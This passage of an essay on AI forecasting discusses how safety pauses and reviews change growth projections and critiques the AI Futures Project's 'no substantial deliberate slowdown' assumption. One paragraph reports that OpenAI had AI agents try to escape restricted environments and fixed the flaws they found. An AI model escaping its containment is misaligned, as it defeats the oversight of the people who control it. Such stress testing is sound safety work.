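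This makes the pauses resemble the falling birth rates that ended hyperbolic population growth. In both cases, growth changed people's behaviour in a way the equation left out. The resemblance is limited because a few executives can end a pause in a day. OpenAI is also rewriting the policy that called for one, so the August response is not a fixed law.

A single long pause only postpones an asymptote's limit date, but a one-month safety review before every doubling would remove the date entirely, as a minimum doubling time for chips does. Growth could still become very fast.

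OpenAI has begun to move towards such a system. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

AI may shorten these reviews too. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed previously unknown flaws that the agents found. If each review took half as long as the last, their total length would be finite and the limit date would return. Month-long reviews would set a minimum doubling time only if people refused to let machines shorten the reviews.

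Other shocks also have both inside and outside causes. Share prices may fall because interest rates rise, or because AI earns less than investors expected. Governments impose export controls partly because AI has become powerful enough to worry them. A model that includes AI progress but leaves out investors and governments will miss some of the slowdowns that progress itself causes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported both a speedup and a possible slowdown: AI was speeding up OpenAI's research, while Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down.

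### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This condition makes the forecast easier to produce, because they don't have to predict what governments and executives will do. Anyone who wants to know what will actually happen still has to predict that.

Suppose there is a 60% chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it until 2028 or later. The overall chance by the end of 2027 is then 45%. The median arrival date moves past 2027 even though the forecast of the technology hasn't changed.

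The word "substantial" is also open to dispute without a written threshold. Twenty-five days of partial pauses at one company probably don't qualify, and a six-month halt at every leading company clearly would. But people could argue afterwards about whether a year of slower releases and repeated safety reviews had met the condition.

The condition excludes deliberate slowdowns of AI but not wars, earthquakes or crashes, so the forecast should already allow for those. Yet most of the simple methods behind it extend trends from a single year in which chips and money were plentiful. This omission probably matters little for a date only a year away, but it would matter more for each year further out.

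Lifland and colleagues, whose forecast assumes no slowdown, also call for an industry-wide pause, ideally followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe. If governments acted on that call and no such system appeared by the end of 2027, its absence would not show whether the forecast had been right. A second forecast that included the chance and likely length of a slowdown would be easier to check, though harder to make.
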